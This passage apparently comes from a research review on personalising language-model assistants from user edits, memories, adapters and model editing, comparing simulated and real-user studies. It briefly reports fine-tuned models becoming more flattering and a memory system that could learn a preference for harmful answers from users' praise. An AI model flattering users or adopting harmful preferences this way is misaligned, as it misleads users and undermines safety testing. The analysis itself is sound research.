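An assistant can also start from ready-made descriptions. Sorensen and colleagues searched 100 value profiles for a small set that together predicted all raters well. They then gave each new rater the profile that best fitted a few of that person's ratings. On toxicity and political opinions, two profiles kept 60% and 51% of the usable information, respectively, and eight did about as well as writing a profile for each person. Raters were harder to group on hate speech and moral judgements. The editor's assistant could likewise start with descriptions of eight common summary styles and choose one based on her first few reactions. Unlike a borrowed example, a general description need not reveal another editor's text.

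### Adapters, reward models and edited weights

Instead of supplying the editor's history with every task, a system can train it into the model. Training all the weights for one person is expensive, so researchers usually train an adapter. In the common type known as LoRA, each chosen weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and training adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training adjusts the numbers in $A$ and $B$ to make the person's past texts more probable. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) describes a design that uses the same history to train an adapter and to fill a store for retrieval.

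One person's history may be too small to train an adapter from scratch. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) lists several responses to the difficulty of providing adapters for many users, such as assembling them from shared modules, grouping users, and merging models after training.

A reward model can also have a personal part, which may be very small. As in coactive learning, a draft's score is a weighted sum of features. The system learns the features from many people, so it needs the editor's own choices only to set the weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* takes this approach. A system can use the scores to choose between drafts from a frozen model or to train an adapter.

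Model editing makes smaller, more targeted changes than fine-tuning. The best-known methods locate the part of the network that links a subject to a fact, then change the weights there so the model gives a different answer. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, use this to store preferences. They also edit groups of synonyms together, so that a preference about a "dog" applies when the user writes "puppy". In their example, a prompted model stops accounting for a shellfish allergy during a long conversation and recommends oysters, while an edited model keeps avoiding shellfish.

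The comparison is a little unfair to prompting. The adapted prompt-based test states a preference once, then adds unrelated conversation before the question. A system with a preference memory would supply the relevant preference again, such as a food allergy when the user asked about restaurants. The paper's own benchmark also consists mostly of personal facts, such as hobbies and pets. A fact like "has a dog" is much easier to express as a single link between a subject and an answer than a standard like "cuts introductions from news summaries but not from letters".

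*PersonaEdit* compares editing a model's weights with prompting more directly. The task was to predict 30 people's answers to an opinion survey using Llama 3.1 8B. The unmodified model was right 33.4% of the time. Adding three retrieved answers and basic demographic data to the prompt raised this to 44.6%. Editing the weights with 200 of the person's answers, selected from a pool of 300, gave 44.7%. Combining the two gave 47.0%, so they seem to be partly complementary. But a frozen GPT-5.4 given the same retrieved answers and demographic data reached 51.5%. A user choosing between a small model she can edit and a stronger one she can only prompt may be better off with the stronger model.

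### Training on edits

A developer who wants to train on edits has to decide how to interpret them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* analyses the three readings described earlier, which treat the edited text as a demonstration, as the better of two texts, or as a cost, and shows that each works best under certain conditions.

Training on demonstrations works well when users edit thoroughly, but it can leave an error that more data will not remove. The guarantee limits this error to an amount proportional to $(1-\gamma)D$, where $D$ is the distance between the original drafts and ideal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that a single edit produces the best text. If $D$ is 0.5, $(1-\gamma)D$ is 0.05 for a user with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.45 for one with $\gamma = 0.1$.

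The guarantee for preference pairs has no such remainder. But the pairs have to cover the kinds of text the trained model will write, and training needs far more data if they cover them badly. Learning from cost trains one model to predict edit distance and another to keep it low. This is the most efficient choice when the first two conditions fail and the cost depends on the text in a simple way.

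The experiments covered demonstrations and preference pairs but not learning from cost. For summaries, training on demonstrations and preference pairs together worked best with both the strong simulated user, who corrects everything, and the weak one, who corrects only a few things at a time. The results were different for emails. The table shows the average number of edits per word of the draft, and its last column gives each method's largest shortfall against the best method in any of the four settings.

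| Training | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference pairs | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both together | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Switching means keeping all three trained models and choosing one for each new draft. In round $t$, the system picks the model with the lowest value of

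$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $N$ is how often it has used that model, $C$ is the total editing that followed, and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores. The first term favours models whose drafts have needed little editing, and the second favours those it has rarely tried. Switching was not the best method in any single setting, because it spends some rounds on worse models. Its advantage is that nobody has to know in advance how thoroughly the user edits. The results were similar when a different LLM played the user during testing. A system with a frozen model could apply the same rule to choose between a description, raw examples and both.

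These models learned from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. At ten summaries a day and 250 working days a year, the editor would need eight years to edit 20,000.

### Pooling many people's reactions

A company can collect that many reactions quickly by pooling them across its users. Code completion suits this well because programmers accept or reject every suggestion, and the tool's developer could train one model on all of their reactions. But that would not personalise the model. Suppose 70% of programmers keep the explanatory comments in suggested code and 30% delete them. A model trained to have its suggestions accepted will write comments for everyone, including a programmer who has deleted them a hundred times. *Principled Fine-tuning* likewise distinguishes one person's edits, which teach a model that person's preferences, from many people's edits, which teach it general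 ones.

Pooled acceptances don't represent users equally. Jiang and colleagues found that accepted code suggestions tended to come from developers who had accepted many before. Training only on accepted suggestions would give these developers' habits extra influence, whether or not they had read the code they accepted.

Pooling can still support personalisation if each training example includes information about the person, because the shared model can then learn how to adapt to the information it is given. Sorensen and colleagues' decoder uses the same weights for everyone and learned from many raters how to use a value profile. Similarly, retrieved examples improved the LaMP results by 12.2% on average with an off-the-shelf model, and by 23.5% with a model trained to use them.

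### Comparing the costs

The main differences for the editor's assistant are as follows.

| | Written descriptions | Retrieved examples | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed to start | One edit | One edit | Hundreds to thousands of cases in the studies above |
| When a correction takes effect | Next draft | Next draft | After training or editing the model |
| Storage per person | About 2 KB | Grows with the history | About 10 MB for an adapter |
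| Readable by the editor | Yes | Yes, but she has to work out the pattern | No |
| Removing one old case | Delete it and revise descriptions based on it | Delete it | Retrain without it |
| Depth of change | What the model can do when told | What the model can imitate | Can add to what prompts achieve |

Storage is a weak reason to avoid per-user fine-tuning, though it is often part of the argument against it. For a million people, adapters of 10 MB each take up 10 TB, which fits on a single large hard drive. Descriptions of 2 KB each take up 2 GB, which is 5,000 times less. Raw examples also take up far more space than descriptions. A thousand pairs of drafts and edited texts, at 4 KB a pair, come to 4 MB per person, or 4 TB for a million people.

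Training is the larger expense. If one adapter took a minute to train on one processor, a million adapters would take almost two years of processor time. The company would have to retrain them to include new edits and whenever it replaced the underlying model.

Prompts have a running cost instead, because the system has to include the personal information in every request. If a million users each make 20 requests a day, an extra 500 tokens per request adds ten billion tokens a day. A short description uses fewer tokens than a set of examples, and a method such as ENOUGH saves tokens by leaving out history that doesn't help. The cost argument for fixed weights is therefore strongest for people who use an assistant occasionally or whose preferences change often. An adapter might be cheaper for someone who makes hundreds of similar requests a day.

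### Whether a frozen model keeps its safety assurances

Yuan and colleagues repeat the argument that leaving the weights alone is safer because every fine-tuned variant would need separate testing. They do not test whether a model with a different prompt for each person still behaves as it did in the developer's tests.

PersonaEdit gives reason to doubt this. In its experiments, personal information in the prompt raised the small model's accuracy by as much as editing its weights did, and in both cases at least 11% of the model's answers must have changed. The figure was at least 13% for GPT-5.4, whose weights stayed fixed. These results show that a prompt can change a model's behaviour as much as new weights can. They do not show that the prompts made either model less safe, because the models were answering survey questions, not responding to dangerous requests.

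Some of the preferences a system stores may be risky to use. In one of the chat collections described earlier, many of the users who praised an answer had been trying to get the model to do something harmful. A system that learned from their praise without checking what they were praising would store a preference for harmful answers and pass it to the model in later conversations.

Keeping the weights fixed does have more limited safety benefits. The model cannot lose abilities through training on one person's data, and a bad description affects only the requests for which the system retrieves it. The developer can return to the tested model by deleting the description. The effects of weight edits are harder to contain. Huang and colleagues aim to leave all unrelated answers unchanged, but PersonaEdit cites earlier research in which many edits caused forgetting and worse performance on other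 tasks.

A developer could check whether a personalised assistant is still safe by repeating the original tests with a sample of real preference memories in the prompt, including some that the system had inferred badly. The developer could test a sample of adapters the same way, but could not identify the risky ones by reading them.

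## Tests with simulated users and with real people

Most of the evidence for methods such as CIPHER and PROSE comes from simulated users, partly because of cost and privacy. The experiments in *COPE* (2026) follow each user through 51 interactions, and according to its appendix, doing this with many real people would require careful privacy protection. Whether these methods would save the magazine editor any work depends on how closely the simulated users resemble her.

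### Why simulated users are easy to learn from

Gröner and Chiou give an example of why PRELUDE's simulated user checks a draft before editing it. Their assistant had summarised an article about the .io internet domain for a children's television programme, in a playful tone with 12 emojis. When GPT-4o simulated the user without this check, it rewrote almost every sentence in a similar tone and used 13 emojis.

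Even with the check, the simulated user's preferences are unusually easy to infer. If its preferences include bullet points, it adds them to every draft that lacks them. It applies the same preferences in round 200 as in round 1, and fatigue never causes it to leave a fault uncorrected.

People often edit much less than researchers expect. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants edited an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their own opinion. They edited so rarely and so little that the researchers changed their planned analysis of the first experiment and recorded only whether each person had edited at all.

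Simulated users can also be easier to satisfy than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 LLM simulators. AI agents succeeded more often with the simulators. The simulators' feedback was uniformly positive, while the real users expressed dissatisfaction when it was warranted.

### What edit distance measures

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, which introduced PROSE, reports several faults in PRELUDE. PRELUDE's preferences overlap, and four of the five sets for summaries include "short", "brief" or "concise". Some preferences, such as "clear", describe what an LLM does anyway. The yes-or-no check cannot distinguish a draft that meets 65% of a preference from a perfect one if both pass. A mistake in the draft can also survive the user's edits, as in the question-and-answer example.

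They also tested whether edit distance measures how well an assistant has learned the user's preference. They created assistants that were each given a different subset of its parts. For "brief, bullet points, parallel structure", there are eight possible assistants, from one given none of the parts to one given all three. If edit distance is a good measure, text from the assistants given more parts should need less editing.

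The table shows some of the correlations between the quality of the description and the quality of the text. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Edit distance should correlate negatively with the quality of the description, because better descriptions should lead to less editing.

| Test setting | Measure of the description | Measure of the text | Correlation |
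|---|---|---|---|
| PRELUDE | Closest to the right preference (yes or no) | Edit distance | −0.43 |
| PRELUDE, but the user writes her own text | Closest to the right preference (yes or no) | Edit distance | −0.09 |
| PRELUDE | Similarity rated by an LLM | LLM judge's score | 0.42 |
| PLUME | Similarity rated by an LLM | Edit distance | −0.11 |
| PLUME | Similarity rated by an LLM | LLM judge's score | 0.73 |

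In PRELUDE, the accuracy of the description accounts for only 18% of the variation in edit distance, as measured by the squared correlation. The relationship almost disappears when the user writes her own text, because two texts that follow the same preference can use quite different words.

The accuracy measure also has problems. In a later run on PRELUDE's emails, one version of CIPHER inferred the right preference 3% of the time by this measure, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet it reduced the average edit distance from 48 to 12.

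PLUME, the benchmark used to test PROSE, removes the editing step, because its users write their own texts. Each user preference has four parts, chosen to overlap as little as possible. A judge scores each part separately, which distinguishes good drafts from excellent ones. The rated similarity between the learned description and the user's true preference accounts for 53% of the variation in the judge's score.

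This makes PLUME better than PRELUDE for comparing methods, but its simulated users are even less like the editor. One wants rhymes, modern slang, semicolons and the format of a screenplay. Such preferences contribute to the higher correlation because an assistant that does not know them almost always fails. Knowing the true preference raised the judge's score from 0.86 to 1.57 on PRELUDE's emails and from −0.91 to 1.95 on PLUME's.

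PLUME also uses GPT-4o to simulate the user, rate the descriptions and score the texts, so the high correlation partly reflects one model's agreement with itself. LLM judges can be poor at predicting real users' opinions. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four of them on predicting which parts of personalised research reports users would like, and they did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

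### The same experiment with people

Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of PRELUDE twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. The assistant, also GPT-4o, summarised short Wikipedia articles, and the user revised each summary for an assigned audience. One version of the assistant did not learn from the edits. Another put the user's last five edits into the prompt as examples, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences. Unlike CIPHER, neither learning version retrieved the cases most similar to the new article.

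In the simulation, each version summarised 20 articles for each of four audiences, three times. Gröner and Chiou used a standard score, BERTScore, to measure how similar the draft was in meaning to the edited text. After a single edit, both learning versions scored higher than the one without learning, but they improved no further over the remaining rounds, apparently because one edit from the simulated user contained everything GPT-4o could use.

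For the experiment with people, the researchers recruited 76 adults and asked each to revise ten summaries, either for children watching television or for busy managers. Of the 64 who finished, the researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes, too little time to read the summaries. They excluded another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign of low effort. Of the remaining 30, nine used the assistant without learning, 13 used the one with examples and eight used the one with the list.

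Drafts from the version with examples and the version without learning were no closer to people's edited texts in the last round than in the first. Drafts from the version with the list did get significantly closer (p = 0.003), but Gröner and Chiou distrust this result because everyone in that group seemed to have cut sentences with little or no rewording. This version also took longer to load, which may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou conclude that learning brought people no benefit.

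These data do not rule out a benefit, because a test with groups this small would usually detect only a large improvement. Adding back the 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged produced the same pattern. A real assistant would also have users like them, and it would learn little from their reactions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model with retrieval might learn more from the same edits.

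The experiment shows more clearly how differently people and the simulated user edit. For the children's programme, summaries edited by the simulated user averaged 157 tokens, while those edited by people averaged 88. The simulated user's texts also had a less varied vocabulary and scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula. The differences were much smaller for managers.

People's opinions of the drafts were only loosely related to how much they edited them. Participants rated each summary from 0 to 100 for how well it suited the audience. The ratings had a correlation of −0.32 with edit distance and 0.37 with BERTScore, so edit distance accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the ratings. Reducing the amount of editing may therefore do little to improve people's opinions of the drafts.

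### People judging finished texts

Tests with people gave better results for CIPHER and PROSE. Gao and colleagues showed seven raters 15 pairs of summaries and counted the majority vote. CIPHER's summary won 11 of the 15 comparisons with summaries that used past edits as examples, but only about a quarter of those with the oracle's summaries. In the PROSE study, 16 participants judged texts based on both PROSE's description and the user's writing samples. They preferred these to texts based on the samples alone 69% of the time, and to CIPHER's texts 92% of the time.

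In both studies, people saw the texts only after the learning was over. Simulated users had supplied the edits or writing samples, following preferences the researchers had invented. The votes show that people, like LLMs, notice the differences between the finished texts, but not that either method can learn from the incomplete and inconsistent edits that people make. They also do not show what the raters themselves wanted, since a rater can tell which of two summaries is more like a tweet without wanting a tweet.

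Gao and colleagues also had three people edit a mixture of 20 summaries from CIPHER and the oracle, and told them which preference to apply. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 77% of the oracle's unchanged. The total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle.

If half of the summaries came from each system, the editors changed about 21 tokens per summary from CIPHER and 10 per summary from the oracle. GPT-4, the simulated user, changed about 165 and 33. CIPHER's average in the simulation includes early rounds, when it had learned little, but the oracle knew the preference from the start. Even on the oracle's summaries, editors who knew exactly which preference to apply changed only about a third as much as GPT-4 did. Reductions in editing measured with a simulated user may therefore be much larger than those for real people.

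### Repeated use

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that learns over several sessions from a user's complaints rather than edits. The user complains when the assistant ignores a preference, and after each session the assistant adds notes about the user to its memory. In simulations of 20 sessions per user, the memory reduced complaints from 2.98 to 1.96 per session with one model.

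They then tested it with 19 volunteers from a university. Each volunteer completed 12 short sessions, in four series of three, over about an hour and a half. Two series covered only coding, and two combined writing, mathematics and coding. In each pair, the assistant had a memory in one series but not in the other. The table shows the average number of turns per conversation.

| Tasks | Memory | Session 1 | Session 3 |
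|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes | 7.95 | 6.26 |
| Coding | No | 9.68 | 10.05 |
| Mixed | Yes | 7.68 | 4.68 |
| Mixed | No | 8.68 | 7.05 |

By the third session, conversations with memory were 3.8 turns shorter for coding and 2.4 turns shorter for mixed tasks. But they were already 1.7 turns and 1 turn shorter in the first session, when the memory was still empty. Subtracting these initial differences leaves a saving of about 2.1 turns for coding and 1.4 for mixed tasks.

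The volunteers were also told to adopt certain preferences, such as seeing pseudocode before code, and to enforce them in every session. This made an assistant without memory especially tiresome, whereas someone with a mild preference of her own might have let many violations pass. In the coding sessions, satisfaction without memory fell from 3.8 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, while satisfaction with memory rose only from 3.4 to 3.9. Some volunteers also found that restating a preference worked better than relying on the assistant's memory.

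*PersonaMail* (2026) describes an email tool that learns from edits, which it stores with the reason the user types for each one. Sixteen people used it to write three related emails in a two-hour session. The first took almost 18 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes 24 seconds for an email written with a chatbot and an ordinary editor. The next two averaged 8 minutes 55 seconds each. But everyone used the ordinary tools first, and nobody used them for a second or third related email. Someone who has just written an awkward refusal will probably write the next one faster with any tool.

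The studies closest to everyday use barely measure effort. In *EvoDesign* (2026), 36 people used a diagram tool with a personalised memory for their own tasks at least ten times in a day. They rated their agreement that it required fewer edits at 4.4 out of 5 on average, but this was their impression, not a count of edits. *Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems* (2026) describes a small study in which a system carried over what it had learned from one expert's edits to the next expert, but the amount of editing did not fall steadily.

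### People's own preferences

A much larger experiment tested models on the people whose preferences they had learned, but it used ratings instead of edits. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model, and another had a prompt describing the person. The third had been fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, and the fourth also had a small set of learned numbers for each person.

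People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two. But the model adapted to each person was only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings, so most of the improvement did not come from personalization. Fine-tuning also made the models wordier and more flattering, which people reward in short tests but may not want in the long run.

This result is a reason for caution about methods that rely on written descriptions, but it does not settle how well they would work for the editor. The prompts contained demographic facts and sometimes a summary of the person's past conversations and ratings, but no edited texts. The preferences were also two years old, and the conversations were about topics such as personal values and emotional wellbeing, not regular writing tasks.

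Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as people did, but they predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own repeated judgements would have. Simulations may therefore help researchers choose between methods but reveal little about whether a method has learned one person's standards.

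### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies measured how much effort people saved over weeks of their own work. A trial that did so would need participants who regularly write many similar texts to their own standards, such as news editors. The assistant would use the same frozen model throughout and spend two weeks learning from each person's edits. For the next eight weeks, it would keep learning but randomly choose what to include in the prompt for each draft, without telling the participant:

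- nothing about her;
- what it had learned from her edits;
- what it had learned from another participant's edits;
- instructions that she had written in ten minutes at the start.

Testing prompts that contain another participant's memory would show how much of the benefit is general. Those with the written instructions would show whether inferring preferences works better than asking for them. Kirk and colleagues' participants viewed asking more favourably than inferring. Choosing among the four kinds of prompt at random would also spread the effects of practice and busy days evenly across them.

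The main outcome would be the participant's working time from opening the draft to the printed version, including any time she spends correcting the memory. Edit distance would be a secondary measure, since it doesn't include the time she spends reading and thinking.

The trial would also have to check that the user had not settled for worse texts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, to match their own style. The edited texts remained closer in style to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone, yet the participants thought both represented their style equally well. Participants should therefore write an occasional text without a draft. Some weeks later, they would compare pairs of their finished texts without knowing how each had been produced.

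Suppose a summary takes six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four minutes between summaries, and the true saving varies between people with a standard deviation of one minute. With 60 participants and 50 drafts per person for each kind of prompt, the standard error of the average saving would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{60} + \frac{2 \times 4^2}{60 \times 50}} \approx 0.17 \text{ minutes}$$

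The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of about 28 seconds (8%) per summary. At five drafts a day, each participant would finish the 200 drafts in eight weeks.

Changing the prompt from draft to draft would make the assistant less predictable, so participants might read more carefully than usual. A second group, whose assistant always used their own memory, would show whether people read less carefully once they got used to it.

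Learning from edits would be worthwhile if the system's memory of a participant's own edits saved her more time than either its memory of another person's edits or her written instructions, and if she later judged the finished texts to be at least as good. If another person's memory worked equally well, the system would have learned what most editors want rather than her own standards. The two weeks of learning would be unnecessary if she could get the same result by spending ten minutes writing instructions.

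## Storing, limiting and revising what has been learned

An assistant can infer a preference correctly and still write bad drafts. Suppose the editor's assistant concludes from her edits that she wants no introductory sentences. It has to decide whether to store this preference and whether to limit it to news summaries. It then has to find the preference when the next report arrives, follow it while writing, and replace it if she changes her mind. Experiments from 2026 show failures at each of these steps.

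### Deciding what to store

CIPHER stores a description after every round, so if the editor cuts a sentence because the page is one line too long, it records the cut as a preference. To store less, a system has to distinguish lasting preferences from instructions for a single task. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes this distinction for coding agents whose users correct them in conversation. It stores a rule for the project if a user says "in this project, do not add new dependencies", but stores nothing if she says "for this refactor only, add no dependencies".

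In a test of this step with 192 instructions, the LLM rejected all 48 that applied to a single task and stored 113 of the 120 that were meant to last. It stored none of the other 24, which didn't make clear when they applied. The wording of these instructions usually shows whether they are meant to last, but an edit contains no phrase like "for this one only", so a system that learns from edits has to wait to see whether the same change recurs.

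LLMs do much worse when they have to find what is worth storing in long conversations. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on about 3,000 series of generated conversations, with a human-checked list of what a good memory would contain after each session. On average, open-weight models captured 15% of the listed items and proprietary models 18%. When the researchers supplied the correct memories, the models used them well, answering 79% to 96% of questions about the user correctly. When the models had to build and search their own, the averages were 48% for open-weight models and 57% for proprietary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 96% to 70%.

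What is worth storing also depends on the person. *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an assistant a written policy on what to remember from conversations with each of the user's contacts, such as a manager's final decisions or a partner's feelings. Compared with Mem0, a widely used memory system that extracts facts the same way for everyone, the policies raised the share of correct answers from 80% to 84% and reduced the number of stored items by 9%. In a larger test with 20 simulated stories, accuracy rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. Even with a policy, the LLM left out only about a fifth of the material it should have ignored. The unneeded items it stores later compete with useful ones at retrieval.

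### Limiting where a preference applies

If the assistant stores "no introductory sentences" without limiting the rule to summaries, it may cut the friendly first line from the editor's letters. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error with a benchmark, MemPABench. Four simulated users, with personalities taken from characters in two American television comedies, each worked with an assistant for 99 sessions covering four months of their lives. They had 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as how much detail to give and whether to ask before acting. Some of these preferences differed between work and private life, and five changed over the four months. The assistant had to infer them from the users' reactions to what it did, because the users never stated them.

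Afterwards, the assistant had to choose the right behaviour in new tasks. The table shows averages over four LLMs. Random choices would be right 45% of the time.

| Memory | Right choice | Right in both contexts, where they differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Retrieved messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
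| Text file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Oracle, told the preference | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The three systems that search a store did no better than an assistant with no memory. In a sample of cases, the material they retrieved contained an applicable preference only 7 times out of 334, compared with 60 out of 111 for the text file. One user, for example, objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. Every system stored the objection, but none of the searches returned it when the assistant next had to decide whether to contact this user unprompted. Similarity search finds past events on the same subject, but a complaint about the assistant's manner can come up during work on any subject.

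The text file avoids this problem because the assistant reads all of it every time. But the file made the assistant worse at telling work and private life apart than it was without a memory. In 27% of the cases where a user's preferences differed between the two, it applied one context's preference to both. For example, one user asked it during a private task to deal with one thing at a time. The assistant recorded this under a general heading and then did the same at work, where the user wanted something else.

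The editor's assistant could reduce such errors by applying each new preference only to the kind of document in which it first appeared, and widening it only when her edits elsewhere support that. If a rule is too narrow, she has to make one more correction, which is better than having a rule that is too wide spoil letters she was happy with.

### From a stored rule to a changed draft

A model can have the right preference in its prompt and still not follow it. In MemPABench, the oracle assistant nearly always chose the right behaviour, but its replies did not always match its choice. For five of the settings, including short replies and hiding its reasoning, an LLM judge found that only 60% of the replies followed the preference, compared with 95% for the other settings. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

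Zhou and colleagues call this the "access–compliance gap". To measure it, they collected 142 cases from one person's work with coding agents over about two months, each pairing a correction with the behaviour that prompted it. They set aside 19 of these as new tasks, with 29 checks of whether the result followed the person's known preferences. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

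| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks | 70.1% |

The agents still ignored nearly half of the preferences when they could see every rule. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it during the work. A check at the end catches this. In one case, where the user had complained about leftover debugging files, the rule tells the agent to remove them and the check looks for any that remain in the finished workspace. The percentages come from one person and only 29 checks, so they would differ for other people, but the comparison between written and checked rules used the same preferences for both.

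TellOnce prepares the checks automatically. For a simple requirement, such as a word limit, it uses a small program. For a rule that needs judgement, it writes criteria for an LLM to apply. The editor's "under 110 words" would need only a word count, while "no introductory sentence" would need an LLM. TellOnce also writes three to nine examples of results that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate LLM call labels these examples without seeing the intended labels. TellOnce uses the check only if all the labels match and the check gives the expected result on every example. If either condition fails, TellOnce keeps a clear rule in the prompt as text and sets an ambiguous one aside. During a task, a failed check can block an action or send the draft back for revision up to three times.

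Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole system with three simulated users. The users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks, and the agents then did new tasks without corrections. The table shows the share of requests in which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

| Model | Tasks | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
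|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Travel planning | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Travel planning | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Travel planning | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

The agents' task success hardly changed. Checks account for only part of the improvement. On ClawArena, a set of tasks in which the information keeps changing, GPT-5.6 Sol's violations fell from 81.5% with PGMem to 58.7% when it was given all of TellOnce's rules as text. Selecting the relevant rules lowered the figure to 55.5%, and the checks lowered it to 39.2%. In travel planning, the same model did slightly worse with the rules as text than with PGMem, and the checks helped little. TellOnce also makes more LLM calls, and the comparison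 did not control for this.

The simulated users resembled real ones in some respects. Given 790 moments from the histories of five AI researchers, the simulator was good at predicting when a researcher would correct the agent. But when a researcher did correct it, the simulator's correction expressed the same underlying preference as the researcher's only 67% of the time.

### Replacing a preference that has changed

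Even a rule that the model follows perfectly becomes harmful once the person wants something else. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) study this preference drift using PAHF, a method in which the agent asks a question before acting, uses its memory to act, and accepts corrections afterwards.

In one example, a user called Kate asks for a drink. The agent has no record of her taste, so it asks, stores "Coke" and brings one. The next day she is sleepy, and it brings Coke again without asking. She tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and it stores this too. Later, when she is sleepy again, it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee and corrects it. Questions help when the agent knows that it lacks information, but they cannot help in the last case, because its memory holds a clear answer that is out of date.

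Liang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $L_t$ be 1 if the agent acts wrongly in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the user's preferences change at most $K$ times in $T$ rounds. If the agent always seems to know what to do, and never learns from feedback after acting, its expected errors in the worst case grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\Big] = \Omega(T)$$

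If it updates its memory after the first error following each change, the total is at most $K$.

In the proof, the correct option changes once, from A to B, at a random time. The requests look the same before and after the change, so the agent's choices cannot depend on when it happens. By round $t$ the change has happened with probability $t/T$, so whichever option the agent picks is wrong with probability at least the smaller of $t/T$ and $1 - t/T$. Summed over all rounds, this lower bound comes to about $T/4$ expected errors. An assistant that ignored feedback would therefore be expected to get at least 50 of 200 drafts wrong, while one that learned from its first error would get one wrong.

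A second result covers requests that are ambiguous even if preferences stay the same. Let $\gamma$ be the share of such requests. Without questions, errors grow in proportion to $\gamma T$. If the agent asks $k$ questions with $m$ possible answers each, and every answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most $1/m$ of what it was, the expected errors on ambiguous requests are at most $\gamma T m^{-k}$. With questions and corrections together, the total is of the order of

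$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

If 60 of 200 requests are ambiguous, one question with four possible answers leaves at most 15 errors, and two questions leave about four.

These results assume that the user answers truthfully, corrects every error, and reveals enough for the agent to act correctly until the next change. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be mistaken or inconsistent, which PAHF does not handle explicitly.

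The researchers tested PAHF with simulated users on two kinds of task. In the household tasks, a robot had to fetch or put away the right object for each of 40 users. In the shopping tasks, an agent chose one of three products, or none, for each of 20 users, who rejected a product if a single feature was wrong. The agents learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences drastically, let the agents learn again, and tested them again.

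| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and so rarely asked anything. The shopping results are less clear, since the same agent improved there, perhaps because it had a second period of learning. Corrections produced most of the improvement in both settings, while questions added between 0.5 and 3.4 points to the final scores. Questions helped mainly earlier, when they prevented mistakes with new users.

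### Learning without spoken corrections

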